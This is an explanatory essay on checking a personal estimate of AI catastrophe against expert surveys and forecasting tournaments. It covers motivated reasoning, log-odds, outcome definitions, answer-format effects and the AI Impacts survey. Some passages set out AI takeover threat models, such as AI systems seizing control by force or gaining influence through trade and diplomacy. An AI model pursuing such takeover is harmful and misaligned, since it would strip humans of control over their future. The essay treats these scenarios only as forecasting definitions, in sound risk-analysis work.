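# Using expert surveys and forecasting tournaments to check a personal estimate of AI catastrophe

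## Private estimates, published forecasts and motivated drift

P(doom) is a person's best guess at the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. For years, AI researchers shared these guesses mostly among themselves. The term reached the wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported Hubinger's own estimate as more than 10% within the next decade.

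Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of respondents concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The 10% figure spread more widely than its qualifications did. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) did report that Hubinger had rated the risk from existing models as low. But Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, attacked the figure as a chance of destruction "by 2030", about six years before the end of the decade Hubinger's estimate covered.

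Suppose a schoolteacher follows the story that week. She has no view of her own on AI and Hubinger knows the field, so she rounds his figure to 10% and adopts it. By March her estimate is 4%. Over the winter she read some articles about new safety work and found them convincing, and no disaster came. Her sister, a programmer, laughed at the idea over Christmas, and the teacher and her husband started planning for a child. All of this lowered her estimate, but the plans for a child are no evidence about AI, and her sister's laughter is very little. If a friend asked why she had changed her mind, she would sincerely cite the articles. Her brother also began at 10%, but he spent the winter in an online group whose members think low estimates are naive. By March his estimate is 23%, and he can cite articles too.

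Neither of them can tell by introspection how much of the change came from evidence. Published forecasts offer a partial outside check. They come from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting tournaments, expert panels, prediction markets and, lately, AI systems.

### A degree of belief

The teacher's 10% is a private estimate, meaning the probability that one person assigns to an AI catastrophe. If she holds it seriously, she thinks the catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten.

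Nobody arrives at a p(doom) by counting past events. Shendruk contrasts it with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which rest on more than a century of aviation data, and calls it "a hunch with a percent sign". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, adds that nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and that no established field has a track record of predicting one. Some people who give these estimates agree, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk at 10% to 20%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes him as saying that anyone who offers such a probability is just giving a "gut feeling".

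Critics are right that p(doom) is not a measurement, but that doesn't show whether the probability is small or large. It is a degree of belief, and a person's degrees of belief should be consistent with each other. Someone who puts extinction at 10% cannot consistently put the death of more than a tenth of humanity at 5%, because extinction would kill everyone. A degree of belief should also change when new evidence arrives and stay the same when none does, and people can break that rule without noticing.

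A bare percentage is also easy to misread. Axios reports that inside an AI lab, 10% can express enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear it as they would a warning from an aircraft maker. Some people also use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Given this ambiguity, it is unsurprising that public estimates vary widely. Axios lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who regards every such figure as a wild guess, at "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

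### Why estimates drift

Motivated drift is a change in an estimate that comes from what a person wants or fears to be true rather than from evidence. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), the classic account of the psychology behind it, distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. People with a directional goal still try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, but their search for material is biased and turns up only a subset of what they know. They keep an "illusion of objectivity" because they don't realise that a different wish would have turned up a different subset. In one experiment that Kunda reviews, researchers led some people to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable, then asked for memories from their own lives. Those led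 to favour introversion produced more introverted memories, and produced them sooner.

Kunda also stressed the limits of the effect. In a related experiment, both extraverts and introverts shifted their self-descriptions towards whichever trait they had just heard praised, but the extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did. Kunda wrote that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". None of these experiments concerned forecasts of distant events, so applying them to p(doom) is an inference. If that inference holds, drift will usually be a moderate revision with respectable reasons attached, like the teacher's over the winter, rather than a leap from 10% to nothing. Vague terms should also make drift easier, since another study in Kunda's review found that people rate themselves above average more readily on ambiguous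 traits, and that this tendency shrinks when they have to use a specific definition.

An estimate can drift towards alarm as well as comfort. Hardly anyone wants a catastrophe, but people can want to believe one is likely because the belief has social consequences. Kunda's definition of motivation includes this, since it covers any wish about the outcome of the reasoning, which here is a belief. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) concludes from a review of the field that the pull is probably strongest where a belief is central to a person's identity. The teacher's brother has told his friends that he is worried, and he has found people whose respect he values, so lowering his estimate would hurt his standing with both.

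Colleagues can exert the same pull. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in the week of Coxon's resignation that concern at AI developers generally rises with seniority. Senior staff may know more, but they are also the people a junior colleague would most like to agree with. If a junior colleague comes to share their concern, an outsider can't easily tell which of these is the reason. Staff who hold valuable shares in their company also have a financial motive to be less concerned.

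Fear can raise a person's estimate by steering their attention, even if they have no wish to reach a particular conclusion. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) attributed the spread of Coxon's post partly to fear being the simplest story and one people cannot look away from. Someone who reads mainly what frightens them sees a lopsided sample of the evidence, however carefully they weigh each piece. Because it includes this effect, motivated drift is a slightly wider idea than Kunda's motivated reasoning.

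Motivated drift may also show up in polls of whole populations. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. The latest figures are 61% and 44%. AI improved for both groups over those years, so evidence alone doesn't easily explain why concern rose 19 points among liberals and didn't rise among conservatives. Liberals may have moved towards alarm together, or conservatives may have discounted several years of progress together, and the poll can't show which. Different news sources could also produce the split without any motive.

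### An anchor outside the reader's head

An aggregate summarises many people's forecasts in one number. It can serve as an external anchor, meaning a fixed reference point for a private estimate. One reader's mood does not change it, so the teacher's hopes for a family do not affect the median forecast of several hundred researchers. If her estimate falls from 10% to 4% while the published figure stays the same, the drop needs an explanation. If both fall over the same winter, new evidence is a more likely cause. The comparison is loose, since forecasters read the same headlines as everyone else and a whole profession's mood can shift, but it does help rule out reasons that are hers alone.

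Psychologists use "anchor" in a nearly opposite sense. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974 as a bias in which people who start from a given number, even an irrelevant one, adjust away from it too little. The teacher may well have this bias, since she heard Hubinger's 10% before she had thought about the question, and it may still be keeping her 4% estimate high. An external anchor is a deliberate comparison that a person makes after reaching an estimate and writing it down. Anyone who looks up the published figure first risks the bias. However, Kunda cites experiments in which people showed less anchoring when estimating probabilities if they expected to have to justify their judgements or have others evaluate them.

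### Forecasters, medians and odds

Anyone who aggregates forecasts has to decide whose to include. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to wonder what the word "expert" meant in the 1980s, when highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock went on to score people's forecasts against events, and the tournaments that grew out of this work identified some people who did unusually well. These superforecasters are generalists with exceptional records on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions, and they may know little about how AI systems work. Surveys and panels include domain experts for their knowledge of the subject, here AI or AI risk, even if none of their forecasts has ever been scored.

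Most published aggregates are medians. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. If five forecasters answer 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 90%, their median is 2% and their mean is 19.7%, with the 90% answer accounting for nearly all of the mean. Both summaries are valid, but they measure different things, and the choice between them matters a great deal for p(doom). Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives a mean of about 14% for surveyed AI researchers, whose individual answers run from 0% to near certainty. A minority of very high answers can lift a mean like that well above what the typical respondent believes.

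Percentages are also a poor scale for measuring changes. The odds of an event are p/(1−p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so they are 1 to 9 at 10% and 1 to 24 at 4%. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. When the teacher moved from 10% to 4%, her log-odds fell by 0.98, from about −2.20 to −3.18. When her brother moved from 10% to 23%, his rose by 0.99, to about −1.21. His change looks more than twice as large as hers in percentage points (13 against 6), but on the log-odds scale they moved almost equally far.

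The log-odds scale is better because evidence of a given strength moves the log-odds by the same amount from any starting point. News that is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that isn't should double the odds, which adds 0.69 to the log-odds. Going from 1% to 2% therefore takes substantial evidence (a step of 0.70), while going from 50% to 51% takes hardly any (0.04).

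### Whether the number is worth having

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, questions whether the "ritual exchange" of estimates is a good way to start serious conversations about AI, such as how to regulate it. Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts was to tie each one to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford observes that waiting is not a satisfactory tactic when the forecast is about the death of all humans. People also forecast for reasons that have little to do with foresight, such as small talk, attention and reputation. And an accurate forecast can still be useless. Harford retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never thought seriously about what form it would take. Even with a perfect forecast of demand, they could have failed to anticipate the laptop.

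People who think the risk is exaggerated make this complaint, but so does Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Shendruk lists at above 95%. He wants people to stop exchanging these numbers. In a thread that *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces, he suggests asking instead for the minimum policy that would prevent extinction, because the answer shows how a person thinks things work.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment* argues that stating probabilities makes forecasters accountable, and that tracking an estimate as new evidence emerges is informative. Accountability helps little with forecasts of extinction, since nobody would be left to score them, but it works for nearer-term questions about AI progress. The argument for tracking is stronger, and Harford's objections mostly don't apply to it because they concern numbers that people say to one another. A number that the teacher writes down in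 September and compares with her own number in March doesn't have to start a conversation or impress anybody. If she wrote "quite worried" both times, a fall from 10% to 4%, which cuts the odds by more than 60%, wouldn't show up in her notes.

Writing down an estimate can help a person see later that they changed their mind, but not why. To find out why, the teacher needs the outside figures, and the outside groups disagree widely. Cosmos Institute compares AI researchers to cardiologists who look at the same scans and put the chance of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. Medians hide most of that spread, but even the medians of superforecasters and domain experts differ by a factor of five to ten. The teacher's two estimates differ by a factor of two and a half, so both could fit between those medians. She could cite the experts in September and the superforecasters in March even if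 nobody in either group had changed their mind.

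## Putting the private estimate in a comparable form

The teacher can compare her number with a published median only if both describe the same event. Before she looks up anyone else's figure, she has to decide what outcome counts, by what date, under what conditions, and in what format she will answer. Any of these choices can change her estimate several-fold. If she already knows that one group's median is low and another's is high, she can unknowingly choose the definition that puts her near the group she prefers.

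The 10% that she adopted in September had this problem from the start. Hubinger gave a time frame of a decade, and the headlines were about the death of all humans. She kept only the number, so by March she couldn't have told her friend whether 4% was the chance of extinction by 2036 or of something terrible happening eventually.

### What has to happen

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a months-long forecasting contest that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, provides two useful definitions. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, a catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, which at today's population is over 800 million people. The organisers defined extinction more broadly than the death of everyone. They asked whether AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000", so an outcome with a few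 thousand survivors would still count.

Other forecasters use broader or narrower outcomes, sometimes under the same name.

| Outcome | What has to happen | Includes a takeover that kills few people? |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | No |
| Extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people remain | No |
| Existential catastrophe, as extinction or unrecoverable collapse | Everyone dies, or the population stays under 1 million, or world output stays under $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years | No |
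| Existential catastrophe, as the philosopher Toby Ord defines it | Humanity's long-term potential is destroyed | Yes, if humans never regain control and their potential is lost |
| Permanent disempowerment | Humans lose control of their future for good, whether or not they die | Yes |

The choice between the first two rows alone makes a large difference. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' median probabilities for AI catastrophe and extinction by 2100 as 2.13% and 0.38%, and the AI experts' as 12% and 3%. The same people answered both questions on the same occasion, and each group's median was four to six times lower when the threshold rose from a tenth of humanity dying to nearly all of it. The two groups' medians for catastrophe also differ by a factor of about six, so picking the wrong question can mislead a reader as badly as picking the wrong group of forecasters.

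Comparing answers to different questions can hide a disagreement. Experts give much higher probabilities than superforecasters for both AI catastrophe and human extinction from AI. But a newspaper could make the two groups seem to agree by quoting the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe, about 2%, beside the experts' figure for extinction, 3%.

Published estimates that are listed together can also measure different outcomes. Hadshar lists the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of about 14% by 2070 beside the tournament's catastrophe forecasts, and it is close to the experts' 12%. But according to a footnote, Carlsmith's figure is the chance that AI systems seek power in unintended ways and do serious damage, for example more than $1 trillion worth, which could happen without anybody dying.

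### The takeovers that a definition leaves out

The third row of the table comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It reports an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people from two opposing camps worked together to find out why they disagreed about AI. The concerned participants, all domain experts, put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

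When the institute discussed the results online, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research objected that the definition probably covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI takeover. He expected the economy to grow enormously under AI control and saw no reason why a typical takeover would shrink it. He also thought whoever held power would probably keep some humans alive. Two of his scenarios don't meet the study's definition, even though humans lose control of the future in both. In one, AI systems seize control by force and kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, but many survive. In the other, they ally with a powerful country and gain influence through trade and diplomacy, and killing large numbers of people never becomes useful to them.

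If Greenblatt is right, someone who gives AI takeover a 40% chance should answer the study's question with about 10%. That person would look half as worried as the concerned participants, and the difference might come entirely from what each expects a takeover to look like.

The researchers pointed out in the same exchange that they had also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned participants' median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. Greenblatt acknowledged that the concerned group seemed to disagree with him, since their figure had risen only from 20% to 32%. The sceptics' figure rose about eightfold, so the ratio between the two groups' figures fell from about 167 to 32. Some, but less than half, of the original gap came from how hard the sceptics thought it would be to wipe out humanity completely.

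This answers only half of the objection, because the 60% question also misses a takeover that kills few people. The authors first wanted something closer to Ord's definition, but gave it up after interviews with experts because they couldn't find satisfactory criteria for deciding that a dystopia was unrecoverable or that humanity's potential was gone. They tried a question about AI displacing humans, but its wording also covered futures in which people willingly defer to AI advisers, which some people would welcome. Greenblatt suggested asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. That is closer to what worries him, though a judge would still have trouble applying it.

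A person can fairly easily make a private estimate comparable by keeping her number for the outcome she fears most, however hard it would be to resolve, and adding a second number for an outcome that forecasters have used. She should also decide what counts as AI causing the outcome. If terrorists use an AI system to design a virus, some people would call the deaths an AI catastrophe and others would attribute them to biological weapons.

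### By when, and assuming what

Leaving out the deadline can also hide a disagreement. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director described how the two camps in the adversarial collaboration forecast 1,000 years ahead. The concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%, this time for a broader outcome that included cases where AI halved the population and greatly reduced wellbeing. Karger concluded that much of the disagreement is about timing, though some of the convergence must come from the broader outcome. Two people who don't specify a deadline could agree on "about a third" without discovering that one expects the danger within decades and the other within centuries.

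A survey can avoid this by asking about each deadline separately. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes one that asked 395 people how likely humans were to go extinct within 50, 100 and 500 years. Someone with a single private estimate has answered only one of these questions, and the other answers don't follow from it.

If p is the probability of the event by the earlier date, and q is the probability that it happens between the two dates given that it hasn't happened yet, then the probability by the later date is p + (1 − p)q. Suppose the teacher means 10% by 2036. If she thinks the danger will be over by then, q is zero and her figure for 2100 is also 10%. If she thinks every decade carries the same 10% risk, her figure for 2100 is about 54%. Her original estimate is consistent with both views, so she can't get a figure for 2100 by multiplying it. She has to think about the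 later decades separately.

Some estimates also depend on a condition the speaker doesn't mention. "There's a 20% chance it kills us" may mean 20% if companies build superhuman AI with today's safety methods. Someone who gives that condition a 50% chance, and puts the risk at 2% otherwise, has an overall estimate of 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2%, or 11%. Published figures need the same check, since some panels give forecasts that assume rapid AI progress.

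Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.225%. When the organisers added one such condition, telling them to assume that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can cheaply replace human labour) had arrived by 2070, the median rose to 1%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The conditional question also left extinction undefined, so the wording may account for a little of the rise. Even so, a reader who compared her unconditional estimate with the 1% would be using a forecast for a world that many superforecasters didn't expect.

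### Percentages and "1 in X"

The answer format seems like a technicality. In one experiment it mattered more than everything above.

The institute recruited several hundred members of the public through the survey platform Prolific and asked them to forecast the same risks as the tournament's participants. Answering in percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Karger was struck that these medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and wondered whether the institute could simply have asked random people on the internet.

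The researchers then surveyed the same pool of people again with a different form. It listed about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a lifetime risk of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in X in "1 in X". This time the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

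The answer for AI had fallen by a factor of 600,000, a drop of 13.3 on the log-odds scale. The articles, family plans and laughter that influenced the teacher over the winter moved her estimate by 0.98 in total. The first answer, 2%, is slightly more likely than getting six heads in a row when flipping a coin, and the second is about as likely as getting 25 heads in a row.

The experiment doesn't show that the low answer is truer than the percentages. The researchers changed the format and supplied the comparison events at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The events themselves may also have lowered people's estimates. When the researchers removed the least likely events from the list in follow-up work, several respondents chose the lowest probability left. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these people might be badly calibrated or might just be trying to say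 that the risk is very low. Either way, they weren't reporting a belief precise enough to distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in 30 million.

Percentages have a similar weakness at the other end. Karger recalled a podcast interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and human extinction. Asked whether that meant a zero chance, she answered, in Karger's paraphrase, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." People mostly use percentages for things like rain and elections, where 15% is low, but a 15% chance of everyone dying is enormous.

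Comparison events can also raise an estimate. Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, how likely a person in the United States is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably killed more people and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The answer is around 1 in 50,000, so her first guess was off by a factor of at least 20 and her second was nearly right. But Karger didn't know whether comparison events help on average, and AI extinction has no death records to check an estimate against, as stings do.

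In 2024 the institute had not yet tried the "1 in X" form on superforecasters or experts. Their answers may well change less with the format, since superforecasters work with probabilities all the time and many of the experts already had a view. But even if the effect on experts were a thousand times weaker, it would still divide their answer by 600, turning 3% into 0.005%. Until someone runs that test, nobody knows how much the format affected the published medians.

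This means the teacher's 4% may be little more than a word for "unlikely", since she has only ever thought of it in per cent. She can test it by comparing it with coin flips. A 4% chance is 1 in 25, which is between the chances of four heads in a row (1 in 16) and five (1 in 32). If an AI catastrophe seems about that likely to her, her 4% means something more specific than "unlikely". If she feels sure it's less likely than ten heads in a row (about 1 in 1,000), she holds two beliefs that differ by a factor of at least 40. She should then record both rather than average them, and treat a later change from 4% to 3% as too small to mean anything.

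Coin flips make a good scale because their probabilities run from 1 in 2 to 1 in many millions without suggesting where to stop. For comparisons with the tournament's medians, she should use her percentage, because its forecasters also answered in percentages. She should never compare a percentage from September with a "1 in X" answer from March, because the change of format could affect the number more than any change in her opinion.

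### From takeover to catastrophe

Most people's p(doom) is about something looser than any published question, so they need a conversion. Here is an invented example. A reader puts the chance of a permanent AI takeover this century at 30%. She then asks herself what such a takeover would involve, and decides that half of the cases would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years and that a fifth would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. To keep the sums simple, suppose she sees no other way for AI to kill people on that scale. Her figures are:

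- Catastrophe: 30% × 1/2 = 15%
- Extinction: 30% × 1/5 = 6%

Without the conversion, she might compare her 30% with the experts' 3% for extinction and conclude that she is ten times as worried as they are. After the conversion, her estimate for extinction is 6%, twice theirs, and her estimate for catastrophe is 15%, close to their 12%, so most of the apparent disagreement came from comparing different things. She still disagrees with the superforecasters once the definitions match, since her 15% for catastrophe is about seven times their 2.13%.

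It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and see agreement where the estimates differ. Suppose her brother-in-law puts the same kind of takeover at 3% and sees that the experts put extinction at 3%. He might conclude that his estimate is about right. But if he agrees with her that such a takeover would have a 20% chance of causing extinction, his extinction figure is 0.6%, a fifth of theirs.

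The fractions are the weak point. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill a large share of people but thinks extinction is unlikely, and he warns that the topic is very speculative. He also argues that most people should act much the same whether they put the chance of extinction, given a takeover, at 10% or 90%. He may be right about actions, but the choice does affect the comparison with published forecasts. For the reader who puts takeover at 30%, the extinction figure could be anywhere from 3%, which matches the experts' median, to 27%.

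Some people who have thought about how a takeover would work expect it to kill either under 5% of humanity or over 95%, with little in between. Their estimates for the 10% and 60% thresholds would therefore be nearly the same. They still need to estimate the fraction for extinction separately, because even killing 95% of humanity would leave about 400 million people alive.

### What to have on paper

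At this point the reader in the example should have a short note like this one:

- Written on 5 December 2026, before looking up any published forecast.
- Permanent AI takeover by the end of 2100, whether or not people die: 30%, or about 1 in 3.
- AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, by the end of 2100: 15%, or about 1 in 7. A little more likely than three heads in a row.
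- AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by the end of 2100: 6%, or about 1 in 17. About as likely as four heads in a row.
- Fractions used: half of takeovers for catastrophe, a fifth for extinction. No AI catastrophe without a takeover.
- No conditions. The figures allow for new laws, for a pause in development, and for the possibility that very capable AI never arrives.

The note should include the fractions because they are where she could most easily shift her estimate toward the answer she wants without noticing. If she later decides that a quarter of takeovers would be that deadly instead of half, her catastrophe figure falls from 15% to 7.5% while her takeover estimate stays at 30%. She may have a good reason for the change, but she'll only know to look for one if she wrote down the original fraction. If a definition needs changing, she should answer under both the old and new wording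 on the same day, so that she doesn't mistake the effect of the new wording for a change in her views.

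## Reading surveys of AI researchers

Whoever wrote that note will find that one of the first published figures they come across is 5%, the median answer in a large survey of AI researchers. The survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest published results are from 2023. In October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, still described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked language models one of the survey's questions and compared their answers with the researchers' answers from 2023.

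The same 2023 survey also yields figures of 9%, 10%, 14%, 16% and 19%, all correctly calculated. The figure a reader sees depends on which question and which kind of average the journalist chose.

### Who answered in 2023

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal), about 21,800 people. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 18,459 worked, and they received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version under the same title in October 2025.

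One strength of the survey is that its invitation list came from publication records, so researchers' opinions of AI risk did not affect whether they were invited. The drawback is that most of these researchers are experts in making AI systems work, which is a different skill from forecasting or assessing risk. The median respondent had spent five years in their area of AI, and only 10.3% had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament chose their AI experts differently, so the survey's 5% and the tournament's 3% come from different kinds of expert as well as different questions.

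### Four questions, four results

Nearly every respondent answered a question about the long run. They had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist one day. They then divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The researchers also randomly assigned each person one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

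| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question: future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control question: human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year question: future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
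| Long-run question: the effect of high-level machine intelligence is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The control question has the highest figures, and its median is twice that of the general question. But extinction through loss of control is only one of the outcomes the general question covers, so it can't be more probable. Chance is unlikely to explain the 3.2-point gap in means, because random groups of this size would show a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. The words "inability to control" probably brought a particular story to mind, and a particular story can feel more likely than a vague event that includes it.

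The doubling of the median makes the effect look larger than it was, though, because it came from a difference of only about four respondents in every hundred. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and few choose anything between 5% and 10%. The share who gave 10% or more was 47% on the general question, which put the median at 5%, and 51% on the control question, which put it at 10%. "Between 5% and 10%" describes the researchers' typical view better than either number.

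A median can also stay the same while opinions change. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents giving 10% or more on the long-run question fell from 48% to 38% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. Grace and her colleagues had widened the survey from two venues to six, but respondents from the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the new sample doesn't explain the fall. Still, it isn't clear that researchers had become less worried, since the mean on the general question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

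The long-run question has the lowest mean of the four, even though it is conditional on high-level machine intelligence existing, which should raise the figure. The format may explain this. Someone who must divide 100% among five outcomes can give disaster a high figure only by lowering the others, whereas someone filling in a single box can enter 50% without considering the other outcomes.

AI Impacts stresses that all four medians are at least 5% and that the 2016 and 2022 rounds gave similar results. Other teams have found lower numbers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and others, which covered 524 authors from the same two conferences and found a median of 2% for an "extremely bad" outcome.

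### Which line of the note to compare

In the previous section's note, the writer estimated a 30% chance of a permanent AI takeover by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. Her 30% is the better match for the survey's 5%, because the survey's wording includes severe and permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. Comparing the 5% with her 6% would wrongly suggest that her views are typical of AI researchers. The survey's 100-year question has the deadline closest to her 2100.

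On that question, the middle half of the answers spans 19.9 percentage points around a median of 5%, so the top of that range is between 19.9% and 24.9%. Her 30% is therefore higher than at least three-quarters of the answers. She is more worried than most AI researchers, which she could not have seen from the 6%.

Even this comparison is rough, because she counted every permanent takeover, including ones in which people go on living comfortably, and some respondents wouldn't call that "similarly severe". Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, but thinks the share may be low because some respondents mentioned other risks in their comments. A headline of "a 5% risk of extinction" is therefore wrong about what people answered, even if the number is right.

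### Why the mean is three times the median

A minority of very high answers accounts for the gap on the general question. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%. The lower half of the answers average at most 5%, so the upper half must average at least 27.4% to bring the overall mean to 16.2%.

The median is the better choice for an external anchor because a handful of careless or extreme answers hardly affect it, and it matches the form of most other published forecasts. The mean gives equal weight to each of the 1,321 researchers' estimates. This makes it relevant to a government deciding how much to spend on precautions, which may not want to ignore the one respondent in twenty who answered 70% or more. But equal weighting also treats every respondent as equally likely to be right, including any who misread the question.

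A reader who hasn't decided in advance which figure to use can pick the one she likes. Going from 5% to 16.2% is a difference of 1.30 on the log-odds scale, larger than the teacher's whole change over the winter (0.98). Shares can also mislead. "Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance" is true of the control question, and "68% of AI researchers think good outcomes are more likely than bad" is true of the long-run question, though both describe the same people in the same month. Of the 68%, nearly half still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more.

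### The 85% who did not answer

More than 15,000 researchers had a working address and didn't take part. Researchers who worry about extinction have more reason to spend a quarter of an hour on such a survey than those who find the subject silly. If this often affected who responded, the 5% is too high. Surveys like this one may also attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. That could push the risk figure either way, since people who expect rapid progress may be delighted or frightened by it.

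Grace's FAQ is mainly a reply to critics who suspect that worried researchers inflated the result. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. People who opened the survey could look at up to three pages before they had to answer anything, and only the third mentioned extinction. About 15% of the people who looked at these pages left at that stage.

About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey, and few skipped the extinction questions. Grace works out the worst case, in which the least concerned 5% dropped out and the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped the question. The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is 5%, the same as their median.

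Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and so have no cause to promote, also gave a median of 5%. The survey's headline figure would therefore have been the same if no enthusiasts had responded.

This doesn't measure the views of researchers who deleted the invitation because they think the subject is foolish. In 2024 Grace included a link where people could explain why they weren't taking part. Twelve did, and two of them said one reason was to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Twelve replies from tens of thousands of people are too few to draw conclusions from.

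The median is vulnerable to non-response, although Grace considers a substantial effect on the results implausible. On the long-run question, 58% of respondents gave an estimate of 5% or more. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone on the list would be below 5%. A nine-point gap between people who answer surveys and people who don't would not be extraordinary. The median would probably fall to 2% or 3%, since non-respondents would have to be very different for it to fall to zero. But 2% and 5% are almost as far apart in log-odds as the teacher's estimates in September and March.

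The measured differences in participation don't suggest a consistent direction of bias. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia also took part less often, and their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was higher.

### Fifty dollars for any answer

Respondents could receive $50 for taking part. In a pilot, the researchers offered the money to only one of two groups, got many more responses from that group, and then offered it to everyone. The payment probably reduced non-response bias by giving people with no interest in the subject a reason to answer. But it didn't depend on how carefully they answered, and nobody will ever score the extinction forecasts, so a respondent partway through a long questionnaire could type 5% after a few seconds and lose nothing.

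The experiment with "1 in X" answers suggests that some people who answer 5% might mean far less. Grace replies that a researcher whose real estimate is one in a million, and who feels obliged to type a whole number, would choose 0 or 1. Many respondents also answered 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they all meant tiny probabilities. She adds that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures, even though they would have had more chances to compare AI with other unlikely disasters.

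These are good arguments against the idea that 5% is a one-in-a-million estimate rounded up. They are weaker against the possibility that many people use "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", with no particular frequency in mind. The researchers found signs of similar looseness elsewhere in the survey. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

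### A question that doesn't mention extinction

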